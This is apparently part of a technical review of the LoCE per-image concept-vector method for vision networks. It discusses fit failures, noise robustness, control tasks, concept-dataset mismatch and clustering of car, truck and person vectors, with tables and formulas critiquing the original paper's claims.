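| ViT | 8.3% | 9.9% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| SWIN | 33.9% | 60.3% | 37.1% | 17.3% |

Starting all weights at one is especially bad for DETR, where 96.6% of the fits failed in one layer, compared with 1.2% when the weights started at zero. Mikriukov and colleagues attribute this to the starting weights being far from good ones, some of which are negative. The sigmoid probably makes it worse, because with hundreds of channels the initial scores can be so far from zero that they fall on its flat parts, where small changes to the weights barely change the output.

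The failure rate misses some bad fits. A vector that marks the whole photograph as car never has an IoU of zero, so it counts as a success. In one YOLOv5 layer, none of the fits that started at one failed, but their mean IoU was only 0.16. When the fits in the same layer started at zero, 4.5% failed and the mean IoU was 0.62. Mikriukov and colleagues describe the differences in mean IoU between starting values as minimal, which is true for MobileNetV3 but not for YOLOv5 or DETR.

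Small objects are another cause of failure. In a photograph of 640 × 480 pixels, one cell of a 50 × 50 grid covers about 13 × 10 pixels. A distant car may disappear from the mask after rescaling, and then no vector can match it. Mikriukov and colleagues think this is the likely reason for the poor results at 50 × 50, but it can explain only a few of them. A mask that has disappeared causes a failure in every network, yet one MobileNetV3 layer failed on only 0.3% of the samples at this resolution. If all networks received the same 950 masks, at most three had disappeared. Masks that shrink to one or two cells may cause more of the failures, because marking a neighbouring cell instead gives an IoU of zero.

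Label errors and objects that look very different from the usual examples of their category also cause failures. In other cases, no linear classifier can separate the object from its background, or the optimiser gets stuck.

SWIN's early layers are the extreme case. SWIN first compares patches only within small windows, then merges the windows in later layers. When fits started from zero at 100 × 100, 96.7% failed in the first tested layer, 24.9% in the second and 47.6% in the third. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that parts of an object lie in different windows, so no single set of weights suits them all. In the software version they used, the first tested layer comes before any comparison between patches and describes each patch of 4 × 4 pixels on its own, which is hardly enough to recognise a car.

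In the third layer, by contrast, drawing random starting weights from a normal distribution reduced the failure rate from 47.6% to 18.3%, and starting at zero with a 200 × 200 grid reduced it to 7.8%. The network and its activations were the same each time, so most of the original failures came from the fitting procedure rather than the layer. Researchers should therefore repeat failed fits with other starting weights and a finer grid before concluding that a layer has no information about a concept. Mikriukov and colleagues used a 100 × 100 grid for their main experiments because a 200 × 200 grid takes four times as much computation.

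Failed vectors should not enter an average or a cluster analysis. But fits fail more often for tiny and unusual objects, so removing the failures excludes more of the objects that averaging already tends to hide. It helps to report how many fits failed in each category and to look at the photographs concerned.

### How much noise changes a vector

Differences between photographs' vectors would mean little if an invisible change to a photograph gave a completely different vector. To check for this, Mikriukov and colleagues added noise to 950 MS COCO photographs, kept the masks as they were, and refitted the vectors. They then measured the correlation between each photograph's old and new weights, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation.

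The first kind of noise changed the brightness values of all pixels by random amounts. At a standard deviation of 1% of the maximum brightness, the mean correlation was at least 0.91 in 16 of the 17 tested layers and 0.79 in the last tested layer of SWIN. At 10%, the correlations ranged from 0.47 in that layer to 0.85 in a middle layer of ViT. The second kind turned a small share of the pixels black or white. With 1% of pixels replaced, the correlations ranged from 0.40 in a DETR layer to 0.82 in the last tested layer of ViT. Deeper layers were usually more sensitive, but in DETR the last tested layer was the most stable under the first kind of noise.

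Mikriukov and colleagues call the vectors consistently robust, with correlations around or above 0.6 even when noise turns 1% of the pixels black or white. But seven of the 17 layers were below 0.6 in that test, and a correlation of 0.6 means that the old weights account for only 36% of the variance of the new ones. Whether that counts as robust depends on how similar the vectors of two different cars are. If they also correlate at about 0.6, noise of this strength changes a vector about as much as replacing the car does. The test doesn't include this comparison, which would be easy to add.

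A changed vector may mark the car just as well, because with hundreds of channels, many different sets of weights can separate the same car from the same road. But comparing the vectors with each other, for example to find groups of similar cars, requires stable weights.

### What the fits cost

Fitting per-image vectors takes about as much computation as fitting one joint vector, since both methods go through every photograph a fixed number of times. With 256 channels on a 100 × 100 grid, calculating the score map takes about 2.6 million multiplications, or 130 million for all 50 rounds, which is little for a modern computer. The masks are likely to take far more work, because someone has to draw or check them. Comparing layers also requires repeating all the fits for each layer.

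The additional computation comes afterwards, when one groups the vectors. Hierarchical clustering, the main grouping method in the LoCE work, compares every vector with every other. For *n* vectors with *C* weights each, Mikriukov and colleagues give the complexity as (*n* × *C*)² in one place and as *n*² in another. The first figure is too high. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and calculating one distance takes about *C* steps, so the time to calculate all the distances grows with *n*²*C* and the memory to store them grows with *n*². The 3,212 vectors of the main test set form about 5.2 million pairs, whose distances fit into roughly 41 megabytes. For 100,000 vectors, the distances would take up about 40 gigabytes, so one would have to cluster a sample or use another method.

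### Several cars in one photograph

A per-image vector still averages if the photograph shows more than one car, because a single set of weights has to separate all the cars from the background. If a near car activates one channel and a distant car another, as in the earlier example with (4, 0) and (0, 4), a photograph with both will give a vector such as (1, 1), which merges the two sub-concepts just as a joint fit would.

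Larger cars also have more influence on an image's vector than smaller ones. The weight *α* balances the cars as a whole against the background, but every cell within the mask counts the same. If a near car covers 1,900 cells and a distant car 100, the near car has 95% of the weight on the car side. Fitting one vector to each image stops large objects from dominating the vectors of other photographs, but they still dominate smaller objects in the same photograph.

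The obvious remedy is to fit one vector to each object. Mikriukov and colleagues decided against this partly because separate masks for each object are expensive to produce, although MS COCO already provides them. A harder problem arises when a photograph contains several cars. Labelling the other cars as background would force the fit to distinguish one car from another, which is impossible if both have the same activations. Using only photographs with a single car would exclude traffic jams and car parks, and the same restriction for the concept "person" would exclude most crowds.

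One could also compare the chosen car only with positions without a car. But in deeper layers each position contains information from much of its surroundings, so a patch of road next to another car still contains traces of that car. Removing the other cars from the photograph before the fit would avoid this, if the edited background remains realistic.

Mikriukov and colleagues found groups of near and distant cars even with image-level vectors, so mixing the objects in an image doesn't hide every sub-concept. It is most likely to hide those that usually appear next to larger objects of the same category, such as distant cars behind a near one. Where object-level masks exist, one can check for this by comparing the vectors of single-car and multi-car photographs. If distant cars form a group only among the single-car photographs, mixing is probably hiding them in the others.

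## Checking how well each vector captures the concept

A concept vector can be faithful in three senses. It can reproduce the mask of the photograph it was fitted to (own-image fit), mark the concept correctly in photographs it was not fitted to (transfer), or correspond to information that the network uses to produce its output (use). The vector for the car on grass had a perfect own-image fit but did not transfer, since it marked a shop window as a car. Even a vector that transfers to every photograph may correspond to information that the network does not use. IoU can measure own-image fit and transfer, but testing use requires experiments that change the activations and observe the output.

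### What a good fit on one photograph shows

How well a vector captures the concept in its own image depends heavily on how easy the image is. Mikriukov and colleagues fitted per-image vectors in 42 layers of their six networks. In 41 of these layers, the mean IoU was higher for the capybara photographs than for either MS COCO or PASCAL VOC. In DETR's last tested layer, for example, the means were 0.83 for capybaras, 0.71 for PASCAL VOC and 0.64 for MS COCO, even though DETR was trained on MS COCO.

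Mikriukov and colleagues attribute the order to the difficulty of the scenes, since the capybara photographs show large animals in simple surroundings. If they are right, a high own-image IoU may mean only that the layer separates a furry animal from grass.

They also remark that people can barely see the difference between masks with an IoU of 0.4 and 0.8. This is surprising, because a mask that covers the whole object marks 2.5 times the object's area at an IoU of 0.4, but only 1.25 times at 0.8.

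### Four kinds of vector on the same masks

The table compares four kinds of vector on the 3,212 MS COCO masks of the main test set. It gives the mean IoU in each network's last tested layer and in DETR's middle layer, where the per-image vectors lead by the most. Net2Vec produced the jointly fitted vectors.

| Network and layer | Jointly fitted | Per-image | Best-matching cluster vector | Averaged |
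|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, last | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| MobileNetV3, last | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| EfficientNet, last | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| DETR, last | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| ViT, last | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| SWIN, last | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| DETR, middle | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.22 |

The averaged vector has a lower IoU than the jointly fitted one in every row, and in the ten other layers that Mikriukov and colleagues compared. The gap ranges from 0.06 to 0.34. In SWIN's last layer, the averaged vector does no better than a single-channel baseline.

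Mikriukov and colleagues describe the cluster vectors as "consistently comparable to, or slightly better than," Net2Vec, which is true of the convolutional networks but not of the last layers of DETR, ViT and SWIN, where the cluster vectors' mean IoU is lower by 0.05, 0.09 and 0.10. The cluster vectors are ahead in all ten convolutional layers but in only three of the seven transformer layers. Gaps of 0.05 or more are unlikely to be due to chance, because the IoUs of single photographs have a standard deviation of roughly 0.25, which gives the mean over 3,212 masks a standard error of about 0.005.

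The threshold may explain part of the averaged vectors' poor result. For "person" in SWIN's last layer, the averaged vector has an IoU of 0.01 and the jointly fitted vector 0.57. Marking the entire photograph as "person" would almost certainly do better than 0.01, since the IoU would equal the share of the photograph that people cover. With the threshold fixed at zero, averaging can push nearly every score in a photograph to the same side of it. Before rejecting the averaged direction, one should choose a new threshold on a few labelled photographs and measure the IoU again.

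### Why the comparison is uneven

In the per-image column, Mikriukov and colleagues score each vector on the photograph it was fitted to. A jointly fitted vector has to work for all the photographs of its category, 169 on average. The difference between the two columns therefore combines the loss of some information from using one vector for every car with the advantage a per-image vector has on the photograph it was fitted to.

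The paper doesn't describe a separate test set for the jointly fitted vectors, so they too may have been scored on their training photographs. This would matter much less for them because no single photograph has much influence on the result. In ViT, 169 photographs supply about 33,000 patches to fit 768 weights. Single photographs also have little influence on the averaged vector, since each contributes less than 1% of it on average.

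One could separate the two effects by applying every car vector to every car photograph. For 169 photographs, this gives a 169 × 169 table of IoUs. The diagonal shows how well each vector fits its own image, and the other cells show how well it transfers to other images. The table requires no further fitting, and it would show how badly single vectors transfer and between which photographs.

The cluster column raises a different problem, because the paper doesn't explain how it chooses the "best-matching" cluster vector. One possibility is to try all of them on a photograph and keep the one with the highest IoU, which requires the mask. Another is to use the cluster that contains the photograph's own per-image vector, but fitting that vector also required the mask. In both cases, the choice depends on the answer that the vector is supposed to find, and someone with a new photograph would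 have no mask to choose by. (Choosing one cluster vector per category for the whole dataset would be fairer, but then each category would again have a single vector.)

Suppose three cluster vectors each have a mean IoU of 0.45, and their IoUs on any one photograph vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.15. Keeping the best of the three for each photograph raises the mean to about 0.58, although no vector is better than the others. In reality, their IoUs rise and fall together because some photographs, such as one of a tiny car, are hard for all three. If the independent variation has a standard deviation of only 0.05, the gain is about 0.04, which is still similar to many of the leads over Net2Vec.

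A fairer test would choose each photograph's cluster without using its label, for instance by comparing the photograph's activations with those of the photographs in each cluster. Alternatively, the test could give Net2Vec the same advantage by fitting several joint vectors to different subsets of photographs and keeping the best one for each photograph.

### When a joint fit beats a vector made for one photograph

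For animals in EfficientNet's last tested layer, the jointly fitted vectors reach a mean IoU of 0.64 and the per-image vectors 0.58. At least some per-image fits therefore missed the weights with the highest IoU for their photograph, since the jointly fitted weights were among the possible solutions. The jointly fitted vectors also score higher, by smaller margins, for animals in ViT (0.62 against 0.60) and for both animals and people in SWIN.

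The most likely reason is that many of the fits stopped too early or got stuck. Complete failures can't explain it, because about 2.7% of the fits in this layer had an IoU of zero in the earlier tests, which would lower the mean by less than 0.02.

The loss may also contribute, because it doesn't measure IoU. Suppose an animal covers 5 of 100 cells. A mask with all 5 cells and 5 cells of background has an IoU of 0.5, while a mask with 4 of the animal's cells and no background has an IoU of 0.8. LoCE maximises the difference between object and background, which is 1 − 5/95 ≈ 0.95 for the first mask and 0.8 for the second, so it favours the mask with the lower IoU. The fit can therefore easily mark too much background around a small object.

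Averaging even improves the results here, presumably because some errors of the individual fits cancel out. The mean of all per-image vectors has an IoU of 0.58 on these animals, the same as the per-image vectors themselves, and the best-matching cluster vectors reach 0.63. The per-image IoU is therefore not the maximum that averaged and cluster vectors can achieve, although Mikriukov and colleagues call it that.

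One can get a more reliable upper limit by running each fit a second time from the jointly fitted vector and keeping the weights with the highest IoU during the fit, including the starting weights. The result can't be worse than the jointly fitted vector on that photograph. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest this starting point for future work, mainly to speed up the fits. But for comparing vectors with each other, all fits should follow the same procedure, because the starting weights can affect the result.

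### Enough weights for almost any mask

One can make the earlier doubt about ViT, which has more weights than patches, more precise and extend it to the other networks. Suppose a layer has *N* positions and *d* channels, and no *d* or fewer activation pixels are linearly dependent. Of the 2<sup>*N*</sup> possible masks on this grid, a linear classifier with a threshold of zero can reproduce the share

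$$2^{1-N}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

The share is 1 when there are at least as many weights as positions. It falls to one half when there are twice as many positions as weights, and beyond that it soon falls to almost zero. The next table applies this to the last tested layers. It uses common input sizes because Mikriukov and colleagues don't state theirs.

| Network | Input size | Weights | Positions | Can the weights reproduce any mask? |
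|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 224 × 224 | 768 | 196 | yes |
| SWIN | 224 × 224 | 768 | 49 | yes |
| EfficientNet | 224 × 224 | 320 | 49 | yes |
| MobileNetV3 | 224 × 224 | 160 | 49 | yes |
| DETR | 1,066 × 800 | 256 | 850 | no |
| YOLOv5 | 640 × 480 | 256 | 1,200 | no |

The problem affects all four classifiers, not only ViT. Smoothly enlarging the map to 100 × 100 cells makes some outlines impossible to produce, but it adds no information to the original grid. Real activations can also be nearly dependent, and some masks would then require very large weights.

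Mikriukov and colleagues rely on the simplicity of linear models to protect against overfitting. This works when examples greatly outnumber weights, as in a joint fit, but with 49 examples and 320 weights, requiring a flat boundary does not restrict the fit.

The results give some support to the view that memorising doesn't explain the per-image scores. The per-image vectors in ViT's last layer have a mean IoU of only 0.52, so they clearly haven't memorised their masks. ViT, SWIN and EfficientNet have many more weights than positions, but their per-image vectors are at most 0.01 better than the jointly fitted ones. In YOLOv5, which has far fewer weights than positions, the per-image vectors are 0.13 better. If memorising explained the per-image scores, one would expect larger leads in the models with more weights than positions, but MobileNetV3 is the only such model with a large lead.

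But if the short fit is the only thing that prevents memorising, more rounds or a better optimiser would raise the IoU, and we would learn nothing more about the layer.

Spare weights are also a problem when the fit is far from perfect. The 196 patches of a photograph span at most 196 of ViT's 768 dimensions, which leaves at least 572. Adding any vector from those remaining dimensions to the weights changes no scores in that photograph, but it can change the scores in other photographs and the distances between per-image vectors. Starting from zero weights helps, because ordinary gradient descent then never adds anything in those dimensions. AdamW still can, because it scales each weight's steps separately. If the starting weights are random, their random part in those dimensions largely remains after the fit.

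### Masks from the wrong photograph

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a good score comes from the classifier itself. They studied classifiers that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of one layer in a language network. Such a classifier might memorise that "walk" is a verb, so they also trained it on a control task, in which they gave each distinct word a random label and kept that label the same throughout the text. The classifier's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

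Hewitt and Liang found that linear classifiers were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging. This supports preferring linear models in general, but it doesn't show that they stay selective when fitted to the 49 or 196 examples from a single photograph.

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) stresses that a control task needs both randomness and structure. Giving each car photograph the mask of another car photograph is therefore better than scattering the mask's cells over the photograph, which would destroy the structure. The swapped masks have realistic shapes and sizes, and each position is marked as car as often as before. Scattered cells are much harder to reproduce than a compact blob, because neighbouring positions have similar activations, so almost any real mask would look good by comparison.

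Keeping the positions matters because photographers tend to put objects near the centre, and a layer may contain information about where in the image each position lies. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models. Its classifiers predict which intermediate states of a chain of reasoning lead to the right answer, and early states lead to it more often. The control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position in the chain. Classifiers trained on the real labels still did better than those trained on shuffled labels in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

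For LoCE, the control would work as follows:

1. Fit a vector to each photograph with its own mask and record the IoU.
2. Swap the masks at random among the photographs and fit again, with the same starting weights, grid and number of rounds.
3. Score each new vector against the swapped mask.
4. Repeat the swap several times and average the control IoUs.

The second step must use the same number of rounds as the first because a longer fit could memorise more. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023) likewise stops the control after as many updates as the real task took. Ten repetitions, the number used in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), should be enough for a stable average.

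That work also expresses the result as the share of the control error that disappears with the real labels. If one counts 1 − IoU as the error, this becomes

$$1-\frac{1-\text{IoU}_{\text{real}}}{1-\text{IoU}_{\text{control}}}$$

With a real IoU of 0.64 and a control IoU of 0.40, the reduction in error (1 − IoU) is 1 − 0.36/0.60 = 40%. With a control IoU of 0.60, the reduction is only 10%, and any mask of that kind would give most of the same score. Mikriukov and colleagues report no such control, so it is unclear which case their IoU of 0.64 for DETR resembles.

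Control tasks assume that a layer can't contain the information for random labels, so any success must come from the classifier. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption because a method that seemed to learn little by itself reached 74% accuracy on random word labels, only 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. With images, a layer that encodes position could similarly help a classifier reproduce a swapped mask. But if a car's mask and a wrong mask are equally easy to reproduce, the IoU is no evidence that the layer distinguishes cars, whether the classifier memorised the mask or read positions from the layer.

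Swapped masks overlap the real car in some photographs, which slightly raises the control's score and makes the real fit look less selective than it is. Leaving out pairs with a large overlap reduces this effect. A second control keeps the correct masks but fits the vector in an untrained copy of the network with random weights. If the IoU is almost as high there, the fit depends little on what the network learned.

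### Hidden patches and second views

One can test directly for overfitting by fitting the vector to only part of the photograph. For ViT, one might fit it to 150 of the 196 patches and measure the IoU on the other 46. One should set these patches aside before enlarging the map, because otherwise most of the held-out cells would be mixtures of activation pixels that the fit has already used.

If the hidden patches are chosen at random, most of them have visible neighbours with almost the same activations, which makes the test too easy. Hiding a connected block and ignoring the patches along its edge is stricter. The block should contain both car and background. Even then, a bad result could mean either that the vector is overfitted to the visible patches or that the hidden rear of the car differs from its visible front. A grid of 7 × 7 positions is hardly large enough for this test.

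Testing the vector on a second view of the same object avoids this problem. The analyst fits the vector to one video frame and applies it, without refitting, to the next, where the same car appears against nearly the same background. This requires only one more mask. If the IoU drops sharply, the vector described details specific to the first frame's activations. If the IoU stays high, the vector captures something stable about this car in these surroundings, although it may still fail on other cars.

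Without video, one can mirror or slightly crop the photograph and its mask. This is an easier test, because networks are often trained on mirrored and cropped photographs. Mikriukov and colleagues refitted the vectors in their noise test. Applying the old vector to the noisy photograph would instead show whether that vector still finds the car.

### When the concept images differ from the task images

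A global vector can also do well on new test images and still fail on the images of interest, if these differ from the ones used to fit and test it. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured this for models that add two steps to a trained network. A set of concept vectors turns the network's activations into concept scores, and a final classifier predicts the answer from these scores alone. People often fit the vectors to a separate collection of images with concept labels because the task images have none.

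Schmalwasser and colleagues ran their main test on computer-generated shapes with a known colour, texture and form, such as a red striped square. Each task image showed one object, and the model had to assign it to one of 36 classes. They fitted the vectors either to the task images or to other images of the same concepts, such as abstract patterns for "striped", and compared each vector with the concept's true direction. They also replaced the final classifier with the correct rule for deriving the class from the concepts, which gives the right class only if the concept scores are accurate.

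| Measure | Vectors from task images | Vectors from abstract patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy on the images used for fitting | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Concept accuracy on task images | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Cosine with the true direction | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Class accuracy, trained final classifier | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Class accuracy, correct rule | 1.00 | 0.21 |

Accuracy was 0.98 on the abstract patterns but 0.77 on the task images, so the first result did not predict the second. The 0.77 is also worse than it sounds, because a detector that always answers "no" would be right at least 70% of the time if the 36 classes are all the combinations of form, colour and texture and occur equally often.

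The trained final classifier reached an accuracy of 1.00 in both cases, so its accuracy did not reveal the problem. The classifier can learn to use wrong concept scores as long as they differ between classes. Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the concept vectors with random ones and, on a standard set of photographs, came close to the accuracy they got with the same number of meaningful vectors. If the activations vary in only *m* dimensions, *m* random vectors are normally enough to reconstruct them, and the classifier can use the reconstruction. A model's accuracy with a set of concept vectors is therefore not evidence that any of them captures its concept.

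Sometimes only the threshold is wrong. With one set of images that showed several objects instead of one, the cosine with the true direction was 0.97, but the concept accuracy on the task images was 0.70. The correct rule still reached 0.99, which suggests that the scores ranked the concepts properly but some fell on the wrong side of the threshold. A few labelled task images are then enough to fix the detector.

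Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a warning sign that requires no concept labels. One trains a simple classifier to tell the concept images from the task images by their activations. From its error rate *ε*, one estimates the divergence of the two sets:

$$\hat d \approx 2(1-2\varepsilon)$$

The divergence is 0 when the classifier can only guess (*ε* = 0.5) and 2 when it never errs. Its correlation with the actual loss in concept accuracy was above 0.9 across pairs of the four image sets.

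A theorem from research on adapting models to new data says that the task error is at most the error on the concept images plus half the divergence and some smaller terms. This guarantee is weak, because a classifier that is right 95% of the time gives a divergence of 1.8, which allows the error to rise by 0.9. The divergence is better suited to ranking candidate collections of concept images, though it can also be high for harmless reasons, such as a different camera. The classifier's error *ε* needs to be measured on images it hasn't seen, because with 768 activations per image the classifier could perfectly separate two random halves of a small collection.

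A per-image vector fitted to the task photograph avoids the mismatch, but someone must first draw a mask for that photograph. Averaging such vectors to mark the concept in new photographs reintroduces the mismatch. For example, vectors from daytime street scenes may not suit a camera that records at night.

Automatic labelling could supply masks for the task photographs, but errors in those masks affect joint and per-image fits differently. When Schmalwasser and colleagues flipped a quarter of the concept labels at random, the vectors still reached a concept accuracy of 0.98, because random errors cancel out over many images. Labels from CLIP, a model that compares images with text, contained systematic errors, and the accuracy fell to 0.56. A jointly fitted vector can therefore be accurate despite random errors in the masks. A per-image vector is fitted to only one mask, so other photographs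 cannot correct that mask's errors. If the mask includes the car's shadow, the fit will include the shadow as part of the car.

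## Finding sub-concepts, overlapping concepts and unusual images

To find out whether a network treats near and distant cars differently, one has to compare the per-image vectors for "car" with each other. Mikriukov and colleagues assume that a well-trained layer uses similar channels for similar things, so that similar objects in similar surroundings get similar vectors. A dense group of car vectors then suggests a sub-concept, a group containing both car and truck vectors suggests that the two concepts overlap, and a vector far from all the others suggests an unusual image.

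### Two ways to group the vectors

Ward's hierarchical clustering starts with every vector as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds the least spread within clusters. For clusters *A* and *B* with |*A*| and |*B*| members and means *m<sub>A</sub>* and *m<sub>B</sub>*, the added spread is

$$\frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\lVert m_A - m_B\rVert^2$$

The process ends with a single cluster, and the sequence of mergers forms a tree. Cutting the tree near the top gives a few large clusters, and cutting it lower gives many small ones.

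Under the formula, absorbing a small group adds little spread. If the means are one unit apart, merging 2 vectors with 98 others adds 1.96 to the spread, while merging two clusters of 50 adds 25. A pair of rare images therefore joins a larger group early, and a cut near the top of the tree will again hide the pair inside that group.

When the tree contains several concepts, Mikriukov and colleagues choose the clusters with a rule based on purity, which is the share of a cluster's vectors that belong to its most common concept.

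1. Start at the top of the tree, with all vectors in one cluster.
2. If the cluster's purity is above 0.8, keep it.
3. If it is not, but the cluster contains fewer than 5% of all vectors, keep it anyway.
4. Otherwise, split the cluster into its two branches and repeat the test on each.

The rule can't find sub-concepts of "car" in a tree that contains only cars, because the purity is 1 from the start and the procedure stops at once. For a single concept, someone has to choose the height of the cut. The size limit also matters for small categories. With 3,212 vectors, 5% is about 160, so a cluster of 75 sheep and 75 cows stays whole even if the next split would separate them perfectly. (The text of the paper describes the limit differently, as a ban on splits that would produce clusters below 5%, so anyone who wants to reproduce the numbers should check the code.)

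The second procedure first reduces each vector to a point on a plane:

1. UMAP, a method for drawing maps of high-dimensional data, places the vectors in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close.
2. A Gaussian mixture model describes the points as a sum of bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre, shape and weight.
3. One fits the mixture with 1 to 40 clouds and keeps the version with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

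For *n* points, *p* parameters and a maximised likelihood *L*, the criterion is

$$\text{BIC} = p\ln n - 2\ln L$$

In two dimensions, each additional cloud has six parameters, so it must raise ln *L* by more than 3 ln *n*, which is about 16 for 200 images.

The map is useful for a first look. The mixture gives each image a probability of belonging to each cloud, which suits overlapping concepts, and it takes much less computation for large collections. Ward's method is a better basis for conclusions because it uses all the weights instead of two coordinates and shows smaller groups within larger ones. If the two disagree, the map is the first thing to doubt, because reducing hundreds of dimensions to two loses information.

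### Near, middle and distant cars

To look for sub-concepts of "car", Mikriukov and colleagues clustered the car vectors with Ward's method, cut the tree by hand, and averaged the vectors in each cluster. They used each average to mark cars in photographs. In both object detectors, DETR and YOLOv5, they found separate clusters for near, middle-distance and distant cars. In the four classifiers, they found clusters only for near and middle-distance cars.

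They suggest that the group is missing because the classifiers learned mostly from photographs of one main object and because their deeper layers have coarse grids. At the usual input sizes, a car that fills 1% of the photograph covers about eight positions in DETR but only half a position on the 7 × 7 grid of SWIN, EfficientNet or MobileNetV3. A fit to such a small area may fail or mostly describe the road.

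The detectors and classifiers also differ in the depth of the layer used. The detectors' vectors came from a layer before the last one tested (in DETR, the second of six encoder layers), while the classifiers' vectors came from the last one tested. An earlier layer of a classifier might have shown distant cars too.

The per-image vectors for "person" also split by distance, and by pose, clothing, activity and background, with small clusters for tennis, baseball, skiing and surfing. These clusters may reflect the sea and the tennis court more than the people. Any vector fitted against a single background, including a per-image vector, has this problem.

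The main weakness of the car result is that the cut was chosen by hand. A higher cut would have given two groups and a lower one five or six, and the paper reports no measure showing that three is best. Finding the same three groups in both detectors is only modest support if the same people chose both cuts and already knew the first result when they made the second.

Schwalbe, who also co-authored the LoCE paper, had already studied the effect of size in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (2021). She used people in MS COCO photographs and defined the size groups in advance instead of waiting for groups to emerge. She estimated each person's height in the image from the marked joints and sorted the people into far (0.2 to 0.38 of the image size), middle (0.38 to 0.71) and close (0.71 to 1.33, where part of the person may lie outside the picture).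 The concepts were leg, arm, foot, hand and eye, and each had more than 10,000 training examples in each size group.

Schwalbe fitted joint vectors in an improved version of Net2Vec and tested them on each size separately. She used two older classifiers, AlexNet and VGG16, and the detector Mask R-CNN. The IoU differed between sizes, but no more than she expected given that the same error lowers the IoU more for small objects. One wrongly marked position lowers the IoU of a 4-position object from 1 to 0.8, but that of an 80-position object only to 0.99. For the two classifiers, she also fitted separate vectors to each size. She concluded that the networks represent body parts in a mostly size-invariant way, from early layers onwards.

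This result is compatible with the car groups, because the two studies measure different things. A single vector can detect two groups that lie far apart, as the direction (1, 1) did in the earlier two-channel example. Schwalbe's result means that sorting by size improves detection little, but the activations could still form several groups. Arms may also change less with distance than cars do, since a distant car's wheels and windows are too small for the coarse grid to resolve.

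Her design would be a good test for cars. A researcher could fit one joint vector to near cars, another to distant cars and a third to all cars, then compare them on new photographs of near and distant cars. If the specialised vectors are no better than the general one, the groups matter little to someone who only wants to find cars.

### Cars, trucks and buses

In a tree or map of several concepts, clusters with mixed labels show possible overlaps. Mikriukov and colleagues found that animals and vehicles occupied different regions, and most mixing occurred within each region. Bicycles shared a cluster with motorcycles, and capybaras shared one with bears, most of which have brown fur in MS COCO. Cars, trucks and buses mixed in all three networks they examined for overlaps (DETR, EfficientNet and SWIN).

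Looking at the photographs in the mixed clusters revealed two causes. Some vehicles had two masks, one labelled "car" and one labelled "truck", which produced almost identical vectors under different names. The "truck" category was also too broad, since it included vans, pickups and semi-trailers. The clusters of cars and buses were fairly distinct from each other, but both contained trucks.

Double labels are errors in the data, and searching each photograph for two masks with different labels and a high IoU can find them before any clustering. A category that is too broad needs new labels. Only the overlap that remains after both corrections suggests that the network itself fails to distinguish the vehicles.

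Purity also measures how well a whole set of clusters matches the labels. Suppose one cluster has 6 cars and 2 trucks, and another has 2 buses and 2 trucks. Their purities are 0.75 and 0.5. The overall purity is the sum of each cluster's largest count divided by the total number of vectors, or (6 + 2)/12 = 0.67.

The second measure, mean average precision (mAP), is based on nearest neighbours instead of clusters. For a car vector, one lists the *k* nearest vectors, starting with the closest, and at each position holding a car calculates the share of cars so far. If the five nearest are car, truck, car, car, truck, these shares are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, with a mean of 0.81. Averaging this mean over all vectors gives mAP@5.

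The paper's formula divides by the number of "relevant items". The example uses the number of cars among the five neighbours, because dividing by all cars in the dataset would make scores near 0.7 impossible. On this reading, a car query whose nearest neighbour is a car and whose next four are trucks scores a perfect 1, so an mAP@5 of 0.73 does not mean that 73% of the neighbours share the query's label.

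The table gives both measures for MS COCO. The "deep" layer lies between the middle and the last of the three layers used for comparisons.

| Network and layer | Purity | mAP@5 |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, deep | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| MobileNetV3, last | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| EfficientNet, last | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| DETR, deep | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| DETR, last | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| ViT, last | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| SWIN, last | 0.61 | 0.70 |

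Purity ranged from 0.22 to 0.61 across the 17 layers. DETR's deep layer had the best close neighbourhoods, but SWIN's last layer had purer clusters. A layer can score well on mAP but poorly on purity if each category forms many small groups that lie between those of other categories.

Purity is hard to interpret without a baseline. If clusters of 50 vectors were drawn at random from 19 equally common categories, the most common category in each cluster would still make up about 12% of it. Shuffling the labels and recalculating the purity gives the right baseline for any dataset, and a purity of 0.22 may not be far above it.

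Purity also rises with the number of clusters, and reaches 1 when every vector has its own cluster. Purity was higher on PASCAL VOC than on MS COCO in 16 of the 17 layers, which Mikriukov and colleagues attribute to simpler scenes and annotations. But their procedure also produced more clusters on PASCAL VOC (24 to 28, compared with 17 to 21 on MS COCO), which may account for part of the difference.

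Their third measure, separation, divides the distance from a concept to its closest outsider by the typical distance within the concept:

$$\text{separation}(C) = \frac{\text{smallest distance between a vector in } C \text{ and one outside}}{\text{mean distance between two vectors in } C}$$

The value was between 0.04 and 0.15 for cars, trucks and buses in all six networks, and between 0.36 and 0.78 for zebras. Pairwise comparisons also gave low values for bus and train, and for cat and dog. In some networks, boats and elephants were close, presumably because both appear near water.

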